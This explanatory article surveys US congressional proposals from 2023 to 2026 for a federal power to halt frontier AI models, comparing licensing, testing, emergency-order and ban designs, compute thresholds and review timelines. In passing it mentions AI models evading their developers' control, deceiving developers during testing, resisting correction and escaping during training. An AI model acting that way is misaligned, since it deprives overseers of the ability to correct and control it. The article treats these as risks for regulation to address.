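# Proposals in the US Congress for a federal power to halt frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

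## What a federal halt power is and how a proposal becomes law

A federal halt power over artificial intelligence (AI) would be legal authority for a US government body to stop, restrict, refuse or withdraw an AI model. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, trained by a small number of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, members of Congress and one advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, have drafted legislation that would create such a power. None of it had become law by early December 2026. The executive branch has some means of its own, including an order of 2 June 2026 in which it asks companies for voluntary access to models up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

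The bills mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of mass casualties or very large damage. Each bill sets its own threshold. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

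### From training to deployment

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of chips adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A government can intervene at the training stage by ordering the developer to stop a training run or not to start one. The developer would still have any weights it had saved during the run, so it could resume if the order lapsed.

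The next stage is internal use, when staff run the new model on the company's own systems to test it, write software or do AI research, sometimes for months before anyone outside has access. A halt at this stage means switching the model off inside the company or limiting what staff may do with it. Whether a law covers internal use depends on its definitions. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and it exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company's use of its own model to design the next one therefore does not count as deployment. The bill's emergency power still covers models in internal use, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out.

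Some advocates regard internal use of models as a danger in itself. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They called for outside examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

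A company can deploy a model in two ways, and a halt works well only when the company hosts the model on computers it owns or rents. Users of a hosted model send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never hold the weights, so the company can cut off a single account or everyone at once. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists what a company must be able to do: stop inference (running the model to produce outputs), end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It also mentions milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. All of these measures require the company to control the machines that run the model.

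An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file containing its weights. Suppose 10,000 people download it before an official concludes that it is dangerous. An order to the developer could take down the download page, but it could not remove the 10,000 copies. Their owners can copy the file again, some of them live outside US jurisdiction, and a downloaded model runs without any contact with the company that trained it. A halt can therefore fully work only before release. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of an existing model's weights as one kind of "substantial modification", a change that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publication, since an order to the developer cannot recall the thief's copy either.

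Foreign developers make this even harder. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website describes a debate among officials and AI leaders over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A US order could bind American firms that use such a model, but it could not remove the published weights from circulation.

### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A halt power needs a rule for which models it covers. Most of the bills use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform during training, and a common threshold is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. The total is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the number of seconds. Take 25,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, manages in practice:

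- 25,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 10^19 operations per second
- 10^19 × 86,400 seconds in a day = 8.64 × 10^23 operations per day
- 8.64 × 10^23 × 116 days ≈ 1.002 × 10^26 operations

With 100,000 such chips the same run takes 29 days.

The FRONTIER Act adds the operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modification to those used in the original run. This matters because developers now do a good deal of training after the first long run. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model falls under the bill.

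The AI Kill Switch Act sets its compute threshold in dollars. It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. The run worked out above uses 69.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million, so the model would exceed both thresholds. At $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover the model.

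Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. The proxy becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because a later model may match an earlier one with far fewer operations.

### Four legal forms

A licensing law makes it illegal to train or release a model until the developer gets an official's permission. The official can halt a model by refusing or, if the statute sets no deadline, by not answering. Licensing once had support in the industry. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The clearest current example is the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would require companies to get approval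 before releasing an advanced model.

Under a testing bar, a developer must submit a model for testing and cannot release it until the testing is over. The bar then lifts whatever the result, unless the law also sets a pass mark. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would set one. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government standards and that the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing can also be a step towards licensing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, pairs a testing programme with a plan for permanent oversight. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the plan must use the test results to recommend licensing requirements, among other things.

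The bills also differ over who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess developers' safety measures. Licensing an IVO does not give a developer permission to release a model, and a bill can license IVOs without licensing AI.

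Under an emergency-order power, companies may train and release models as they like until an official finds a danger that the statute describes. The official can then order a model suspended or restricted. How the statute words this trigger for an order determines how early the official can act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, summarises the FRONTIER Act's trigger as an imminent catastrophic risk, which would allow an order before any harm. The Kill Switch Act requires a company under such an order to preserve the model's weights, so that it could restart the model later. For an open-weight model, an emergency order will often come too late, and only a power that applies before release is much use.

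A ban leaves the least to officials' judgment. Congress itself forbids a kind of model or development, so nobody has to apply for approval or find that a particular system is dangerous. Lifting the ban takes another act of Congress, unless the first one included an expiry date or a condition for ending it. The definition of what is banned matters more than in the other forms, because officials can't correct it if it covers too much or too little.

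A bill can combine these forms. The SAFE AI Act includes a testing requirement and emergency orders, and it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit resembles a partial ban whose terms an agency can adjust.

### From a framework to a statute

Press coverage tends to call all of these proposals "bills", but some are much further along than others. A framework or outline is a list of aims without statutory language. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published one in November 2026, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), called the legislation itself "forthcoming". (Confusingly, the FRONTIER Act uses "frontier AI framework" for something else, the document in which a developer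 sets out its own safety procedures.)

A model bill is a full statutory text written by an outside group, such as the Center for AI Policy, and it has no legal standing until a member of Congress adopts it. Companies also draft bills. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a text that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The text would let the government block the launch of a model above a set level of risk, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

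Members of Congress publish a discussion draft to collect objections before they commit to a text. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June 2026, and Obernolte's office invited comments from experts and the public in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same package.

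The first formal step is introduction, when the bill gets a number and goes to one or more committees with authority over its subject. The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 and went the same day to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber, but most bills end because the committee does not act on them.

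A committee vote does not guarantee a floor vote, because the majority's leaders largely control what the chamber takes up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that same week for a vote on their own AI bill. In the Senate, a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes just to end debate. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The President can sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

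A bill must complete all these steps within one Congress, which lasts two years. If it has not become law by the end, it lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number and start again from referral. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act one month before that, on 3 December 2026, according to the date on the release that Targeted News Service carried. The SAFE AI Act was published as draft text on 2 December but has not been introduced, and its sponsors will probably have to introduce it in the next Congress.

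The table lists the proposals by date. It leaves out a kill switch bill that Sen. John Kennedy planned to introduce on 16 September 2026. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that plan and Sen. Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Proposal | Sponsors or author | Date and status | Form of power | Body that would hold it |
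|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | September 2023, framework | Licence | New independent oversight body |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act | Center for AI Policy | April 2024, model bill | Licence; emergency order | New Frontier AI Systems Administration |
| Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks | Sens. Romney (R), Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), King (I) | April 2024, framework | Licence | Left open |
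| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Sens. Romney, Reed, Jerry Moran, King, Hassan (D) | December 2024, introduced; lapsed January 2025 | Approval before release | New office in the Commerce Department |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | September 2025, introduced | No release until tested | Energy Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | 23 July 2026, introduced | Emergency order | Homeland Security Secretary |
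| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | 23 July 2026, introduced | Emergency order | Commerce Secretary |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sen. Sanders (I) | Reported 15 September 2026 | Ban | Congress, by statute |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | 2 December 2026, discussion draft | Testing bar; emergency order; limits on capability growth | Commerce Secretary and CAISI |
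| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026, introduced | Licence | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | By 4 December 2026 | Power to block dangerous models | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

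## Approval before release: the senators' licensing proposals

A licensing law puts the burden of proof on the developer. Companies can sell most products in the United States unless the government shows that they are dangerous. Under a licensing law, the company must first satisfy an official that the product should be released, and doubt counts against release. Congress already applies this rule to a few products whose failures can kill many people. A drug maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from clinical trials before selling a new drug. An aircraft manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a new design, and a utility needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor.

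Supporters of similar rules for AI argue mainly from the failure of self-regulation. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that lawmakers had left technology companies to regulate themselves for a decade and had failed on both social media and foreign interference online. He added that unenforceable voluntary commitments "will not cut it". Three days later ARI and its coalition told Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for licensing. A government can also enforce standards through fines or emergency orders. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, came closer to the approach used for drugs and aircraft. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported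 that he called for certification of new AI models and a new federal agency.

The older licensing systems apply both before and after a product is sold. A drug company has to clear its plans with the FDA before it tests a drug on people, and a utility needs permission before it starts building. The FDA can also withdraw an approved drug, and the aviation regulator can ground a fleet. An AI licence that covered only release would let a company use a dangerous model on its own systems for months. If the licence ended at release, regulators could do nothing about a danger discovered a week later. None of the four Senate designs, as published or reported, clearly applies both before and after release.

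### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law when they published their framework in September 2023. It proposed an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with this body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations. The text from Blumenthal's office gives GPT-4 as an example of the first and facial recognition as an example of the second.

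The framework's two examples, GPT-4 and facial recognition, make it broader than later bills. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold that many later proposals adopted. Including facial recognition brings in companies far from the frontier, since a small firm can build such a system with a tiny fraction of that compute.

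To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. These conditions concern how a company operates. A company could apparently meet them by having a testing programme, whatever the tests found, whereas a drug's approval depends on that drug's test results. The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", which also suggests one licence per company.

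The framework doesn't specify whether each model needs its own licence or a company holds a single licence. The difference would matter if a licensed company trained a model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens. If each model needed its own licence, the oversight body could refuse this one and leave the rest of the business alone. Under a single company licence, the body would have to allow the release or threaten everything the company sells.

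The framework also has no compute threshold, no safety standard that a model must meet, no deadline for a decision and no penalty for releasing a model without a licence. It doesn't specify where in government the oversight body would sit or who would appoint its members. It does propose strong conflict-of-interest rules to stop the industry from capturing its regulator and to limit the movement of staff between the two.

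It is unclear how far the framework would cover training and internal use. Companies "developing" models would have to register, so the duty could apply before a model is finished and might give the licensing body some say over training. But the only safety check tied to a particular stage is testing before deployment. The duty to maintain the four programmes implies that a developer with a model already on the market could lose its licence by dropping them, but the framework describes no procedure for revocation and does not provide for recalling a model.

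Existing law would fill part of that gap. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence. It can skip those steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The Act only sets the procedure for revoking a licence, so Congress would still have to grant the power to revoke one.

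Blumenthal and Hawley turned to mandatory testing in 2025 with the AI Risk Evaluation Act, Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The Romney group's framework and S. 5616

In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine proposed a narrower framework that dealt only with extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Developers would notify the government before starting a large training run and obtain a licence before release. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model might be approved for open release and a riskier one only for sale to vetted customers. The senators listed several bodies that could hold the licensing power, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

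By December 2024 the senators had chosen the Commerce Department. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined as a fifth sponsor. The bill omits the tiers and the notice before training.

A model has to meet three conditions to fall under S. 5616:

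- its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it;
- it is broadly capable and general-purpose, or its purpose is to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
- users in the United States have access to it.

The law is about models that nobody has released yet, but the third condition, read literally, could exclude a model until the day of release unless a court counted the company's own staff as users. The Commerce Secretary would have to recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

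The President would appoint, with Senate confirmation, an Under Secretary of Commerce with a background in national security to run the office. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorises $50 million for the office.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
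|---|---|---|
| Set up the office | Commerce Secretary | 180 days after enactment |
| Design the evaluation and issue regulations | Under Secretary | 1 year after enactment |
| Evaluate the model, send results and written notice | Developer | None, but the Secretary may set one |
| Review the model (optional) | Under Secretary | 90 days after accepting the notice |
| Report the result and any prohibition | Under Secretary | 5 days after the review ends |
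| Review a refused model again, at the developer's request | Under Secretary | 90 days after the request |
| Decide an appeal | Commerce Secretary | 90 days |

The developer runs the office's evaluation on its own model. The Under Secretary then scores the results against a standard rubric and can demand further materials. It is unclear whether those materials could include direct access to the model.

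The evaluation measures how much a model raises risk above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without any covered frontier model. If a test group with textbooks and a search engine completed three of ten steps towards a nerve agent, and a second group that also had the model completed seven, the added risk would be four steps. The rubric also accounts for safeguards, so a very capable model could still pass if it reliably refused to help with such tasks.

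The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment only after finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The bill forbids the office to require tests for any other risk. If a model deceived its developer during testing or resisted attempts to correct it, the office could block its deployment only by treating that behaviour as a cyber risk. This looks like a serious gap in 2026, when both Schiff and the ARI coalition give loss of control as one of their main reasons for legislation. The closest the bill comes to addressing it is requiring a study of unforeseen risks within three years of enactment and every two years after that.

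S. 5616 is also weaker than a true licence and closer to a veto, because its central prohibition applies only to a model that the Under Secretary has already refused. The text does not expressly forbid a developer to release a model the day after sending in its notice. The Secretary could close this gap with a regulation requiring notice 90 days before release, and presumably would. Even then, the developer could release the model if the Under Secretary decided against a review or missed the deadline.

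Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other breaches, such as skipping the evaluation, carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. Ninety days of maximum fines would total $90 million, less than the roughly $139 million cost of the training run calculated earlier. A large company might accept those fines in order to release a model early. The prison term would probably deter its executives more, but it applies only after approval has been refused. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce any of the bill's requirements.

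The bill regulates training but gives no one the power to stop it. While building a model, developers would have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model misbehave) and protect the model's weights according to federal cybersecurity standards. Owners of large data centres would have to report each site's location and owner. The reporting threshold is a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. A site with 25,000 of these chips could complete a 10^26-operation training run in 116 days, yet it would reach a quarter of the threshold. A developer could therefore train a covered model at a site that nobody had to report.

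The power to prohibit deployment does not cover internal use, because "deploy" means giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing the weights.

S. 5616 contains no recall clause. A review can begin only when someone "seeking to deploy" a model gives notice, or when a developer asks for another review after a refusal. If the office cleared a model in March and researchers found in June that a simple trick defeated its safeguards, the Under Secretary could not reopen the case. If a developer released a hosted model during its review and was then refused, the government could argue that each further day of access was a new deployment. That argument would stretch the text, and it would not help with a model the office had already cleared.

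Romney and his colleagues introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, 15 days before the end of the 118th Congress. It went to the Commerce Committee and lapsed there when the Congress ended. Romney left the Senate at the same time.

### The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026

The next attempt had much stronger political backing. It was written by John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold reported on 10 September that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft and the senators might introduce it the following week. Her sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, probably in large part because Thune controls the Senate floor.

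Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the bill's terms from a Reuters report whose sources included two Senate aides and a lobbyist in the talks. Developers would have a legal duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models, which in the United States meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

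This was not quite a licensing scheme either, because none of the reported terms would require a developer to wait for permission. The government would have to determine for itself that a model was unsafe and be ready to defend that decision in court, so most of the burden of proof would stay with the government.

The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have, and they disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the aim as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". That description is narrower than S. 5616, which also covers chemical, radiological and cyber risks.

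The reported blocking power applies to release. The duty of care would affect earlier work, because it concerns how a company designs a model. But courts usually apply such duties after something has gone wrong, when they decide whether the company took enough care. Stan mentions no power over training runs or internal use, and none to recall a model already on the market.

The draft would also override state AI laws. The ARI letter went to Thune and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer two days after Stan's article appeared. It called for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and warned Congress against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

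The senators appear never to have introduced the bill. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and in September he said only that the committee might hold one. On 15 September Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's other AI bills. A day later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections.

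Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, issued a separate framework of six principles on 7 October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December, and the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft was not among them.

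### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill, one of the three, had no Republican sponsor, but Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" for advanced models, though they don't give the threshold for "advanced".

Independent verification organizations would test models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the system of evaluations and could block dangerous models. A good report from a private tester would presumably not be enough for approval, since the government could still refuse. The use of independent testers differs from S. 5616, under which developers test their own models. It is closer to what Schiff favoured in September, when he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies".

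Under a true licence, by contrast, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. If the regulator receives ten applications and has staff for only five, the other five models must wait. A deadline for the regulator, and a rule for what happens if it misses that deadline, therefore matter more to developers under the MONITOR Act than under S. 5616. Hashim and colleagues mention neither.

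In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI "development", but his bill's approval requirement applies to release. Hashim and colleagues single out another bill, the SAFE AI Act, for testing models before internal use and limiting how fast capabilities grow. In a September essay, Schiff had wanted legislation to make sure that companies "properly and safely pace new developments", but his bill seems to do less about this than the essay suggested.

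It is less clear whether the regulator could withdraw an approval. All three December bills would give the government power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe no procedure for revoking a licence under the MONITOR Act. They mention emergency halt orders only in the SAFE AI Act. If the MONITOR Act allows revocation, the public-safety exception in the Administrative Procedure Act could let the regulator act immediately against a hosted model. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the developer's next application, as under S. 5616.

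The MONITOR Act and the other two December bills leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the September draft. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

### Delay and the protection of incumbents

Critics usually object that licensing delays useful products and shelters established companies from competition. The delay is easiest to estimate for S. 5616, the only one of the four designs with published deadlines. Its first review could take 90 days, three times as long as a 10^26-operation training run on 100,000 H100 chips. The 90 days begin only when the Under Secretary accepts the notice, so an overworked office could gain time by returning incomplete filings.

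A developer that appealed a refusal at once could wait 185 days from the acceptance of its notice: 90 for the review, 5 for the result and 90 for the appeal. If it asked for a second review first, the total would rise to 280 days (two 95-day rounds and the 90-day appeal), plus any time it needed to improve the model. Companies replace their best models within months, so the model might be out of date before it reached a customer.

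The sponsors can reply that companies already wait for approval. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration runs a de facto licensing system without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the public market. In August, Senator Warner's office (2026) published a letter in which five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as effectively a formal version of the current approach.

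This is a good answer for a law like S. 5616, which provides a deadline, an explanation for each refusal and an appeal. It is weaker for the MONITOR Act unless that bill has similar guarantees. It also depends on the executive review lasting, and a later president could drop it far more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

Delay also has less effect on safety than either side tends to suggest. Customers and competitors would wait three months while the office studied a model, but the developer's staff could go on using it, including to build its successor. That is acceptable if the main worry is misuse by the public. However, a licence that covers only release does little to address the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research, and it gives companies a reason to keep their strongest models in-house for longer.

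S. 5616 includes a statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", and Schiff wrote that regulation should not "lock in monopolies" or cede ground to China. These statements are not binding, so protection for new entrants has to come from the operative clauses, mainly the compute threshold. A start-up that cannot afford a training run costing about $139 million is exempt from S. 5616, and the September draft would have covered only companies at the very top. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework offers much less protection, because even a small facial recognition company would need a licence.

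The threshold can still catch small firms, because S. 5616 counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. For example, a large company might publish the weights of a model above the threshold, and a five-person firm might spend $20,000 adapting it to review legal contracts. Before selling the result, the firm would have to run the full federal evaluation for weapons and cyber risks and meet the federal standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could offer technical help but would not have to. An exemption for minor modifications would solve most of this problem, but the bill does not include one.

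The baseline creates a second advantage for established companies. The office would measure each model's added risk against what a person could do with no frontier model, even after such models had become common. A company that released a model before the rules took effect would never have to submit it for review, and the office could not withdraw it. If a competitor submitted an equally capable model a year later, it would show the same added risk over the baseline, and the office could refuse it. The Under Secretary would have discretion to take the older model into account, but the bill does not require it. The office could hold both companies to the same standard if it had the power to recall models already on the market.

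## The Center for AI Policy's model acts

The Center for AI Policy proposed a much broader halt power than any of the senators. Its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would require the developer of a dangerous model to get separate permits for its chips, its training run, the finished weights and the deployment. The government could suspend those permits in an emergency. The act would therefore apply both before and after release, which none of the Senate designs clearly does.

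The group started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, according to a May 2025 fundraising post by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. An early statement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, explains why the group wanted such a broad law. The founders thought that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avert a catastrophe. Governments would first need to secure computing resources, understand the risks and prepare to shut projects down.

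The act also corresponds to part of a 284-page action plan that the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department. The fourth of the plan's five "lines of effort" calls for a regulatory agency and a legal liability framework. The Center for AI Policy presented the act as the counterpart of that line in *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, a page dated 11 March 2024. It praised Gladstone's work but did not endorse every suggestion.

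The group formally launched the act on 9 April with *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it, Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk, so the government must be ready "to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency".

### The tiers of concern

The act would create an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its administrator with Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI-related shares, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could hire faster than most federal agencies and pay 150% of the usual base salary for many posts.

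Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the text clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). The act sorts models by how much concern they raise, with initial thresholds based on a mix of compute and test scores.

| Tier | Initial line | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, and outside the higher tiers | Register the training plan; test every month; stop training at 80% on any listed benchmark |
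| High concern | 80% on any listed benchmark, a capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | Agency to define within 12 months of passage | Agency to set deployment requirements within 30 months of passage |

The threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the 10^26 in S. 5616. The cluster of 25,000 chips described earlier would reach it in about 28 hours, for roughly $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Mowshowitz thought it too low. But crossing it requires only registration and monthly tests, and the heavier duties depend mainly on what a model can do, so a low threshold does less harm here than it would in a licensing law.

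That makes the monthly test very important. In 30 days, however, the same cluster performs about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26-operation run in 29 days, so a developer could start just after one test and have a finished high-concern model before the next was due. Testing each time a run had used a set amount of compute would have been safer than testing monthly.

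The registration form also requires the developer to state, before training begins, the model's purpose, the training location, the maximum compute it will use and its final benchmark scores. The developer can only forecast those scores at that stage, and Mowshowitz found the demand for them strange.

### Four permits for one model

Each permit in the high-concern tier covers a particular thing, and a company that changes it substantially has to apply again:

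- **Hardware:** one collection of chips. Officials would score the applicant on checks of customers' identities, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft.
- **Training:** one system, with its features declared in advance. The criteria include a theory of how its capabilities will develop, a compute budget, a plan for dealing with surprises (if necessary by halting the run) and protection against the model escaping during training.
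- **Weights:** possession of one set of weights. Officials would consider how dangerous they are and how well the holder prevents theft and access by people without permits.
- **Deployment:** one final version for a specified group of users. The applicant would need evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down. Officials would also consider whether it could replicate itself, advance AI capabilities or help with weapons and hacking.

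The weights permit covers internal use, which the veto in S. 5616 does not. A company would need permission even to keep a high-concern model, and the act makes it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. The deployment criteria also cover loss of control, which S. 5616 covers only if it counts as a cyber risk. Green-Lowe criticised Romney's bill for this omission in 2025.

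A grandfather clause exempts existing systems, which would give established companies some of the same advantage they would have under S. 5616.

Panels of three randomly selected officials, whom the act calls "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. If a company applied for hardware and training together, and later for weights and deployment together, it would wait up to 120 days in total. Four separate applications in a row could take 240 days. The act also allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet its deadline.

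A company that lost its case could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to court. Mowshowitz objected that criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse error, whereas here the worse error is approving a dangerous model. He would have preferred easier requirements with fewer chances to meet them. Jules Robins, the only person to answer his request on Twitter for others to read the bill, liked that the procedure favoured refusal in contested cases and let a second official challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

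Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the scoring. The act lists what officials should consider but lets the agency set the pass marks, so a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what approval required. Officials could also consider the applicant's reputation, which they might use to reject a reckless company or one that had annoyed the government. Newcomers would have no reputation to consider. He wanted more of the criteria to be fixed requirements. This seems right, particularly for matters such as weight security, where an agency could publish a standard and test a company against it.

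The act would let applicants submit a form of under two pages, instead of going through the full procedure, for uses such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generation. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that a developer's stated purpose was a good guide to a model's dangers. Robins saw a related loophole, since a powerful model trained for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might acquire much broader abilities.

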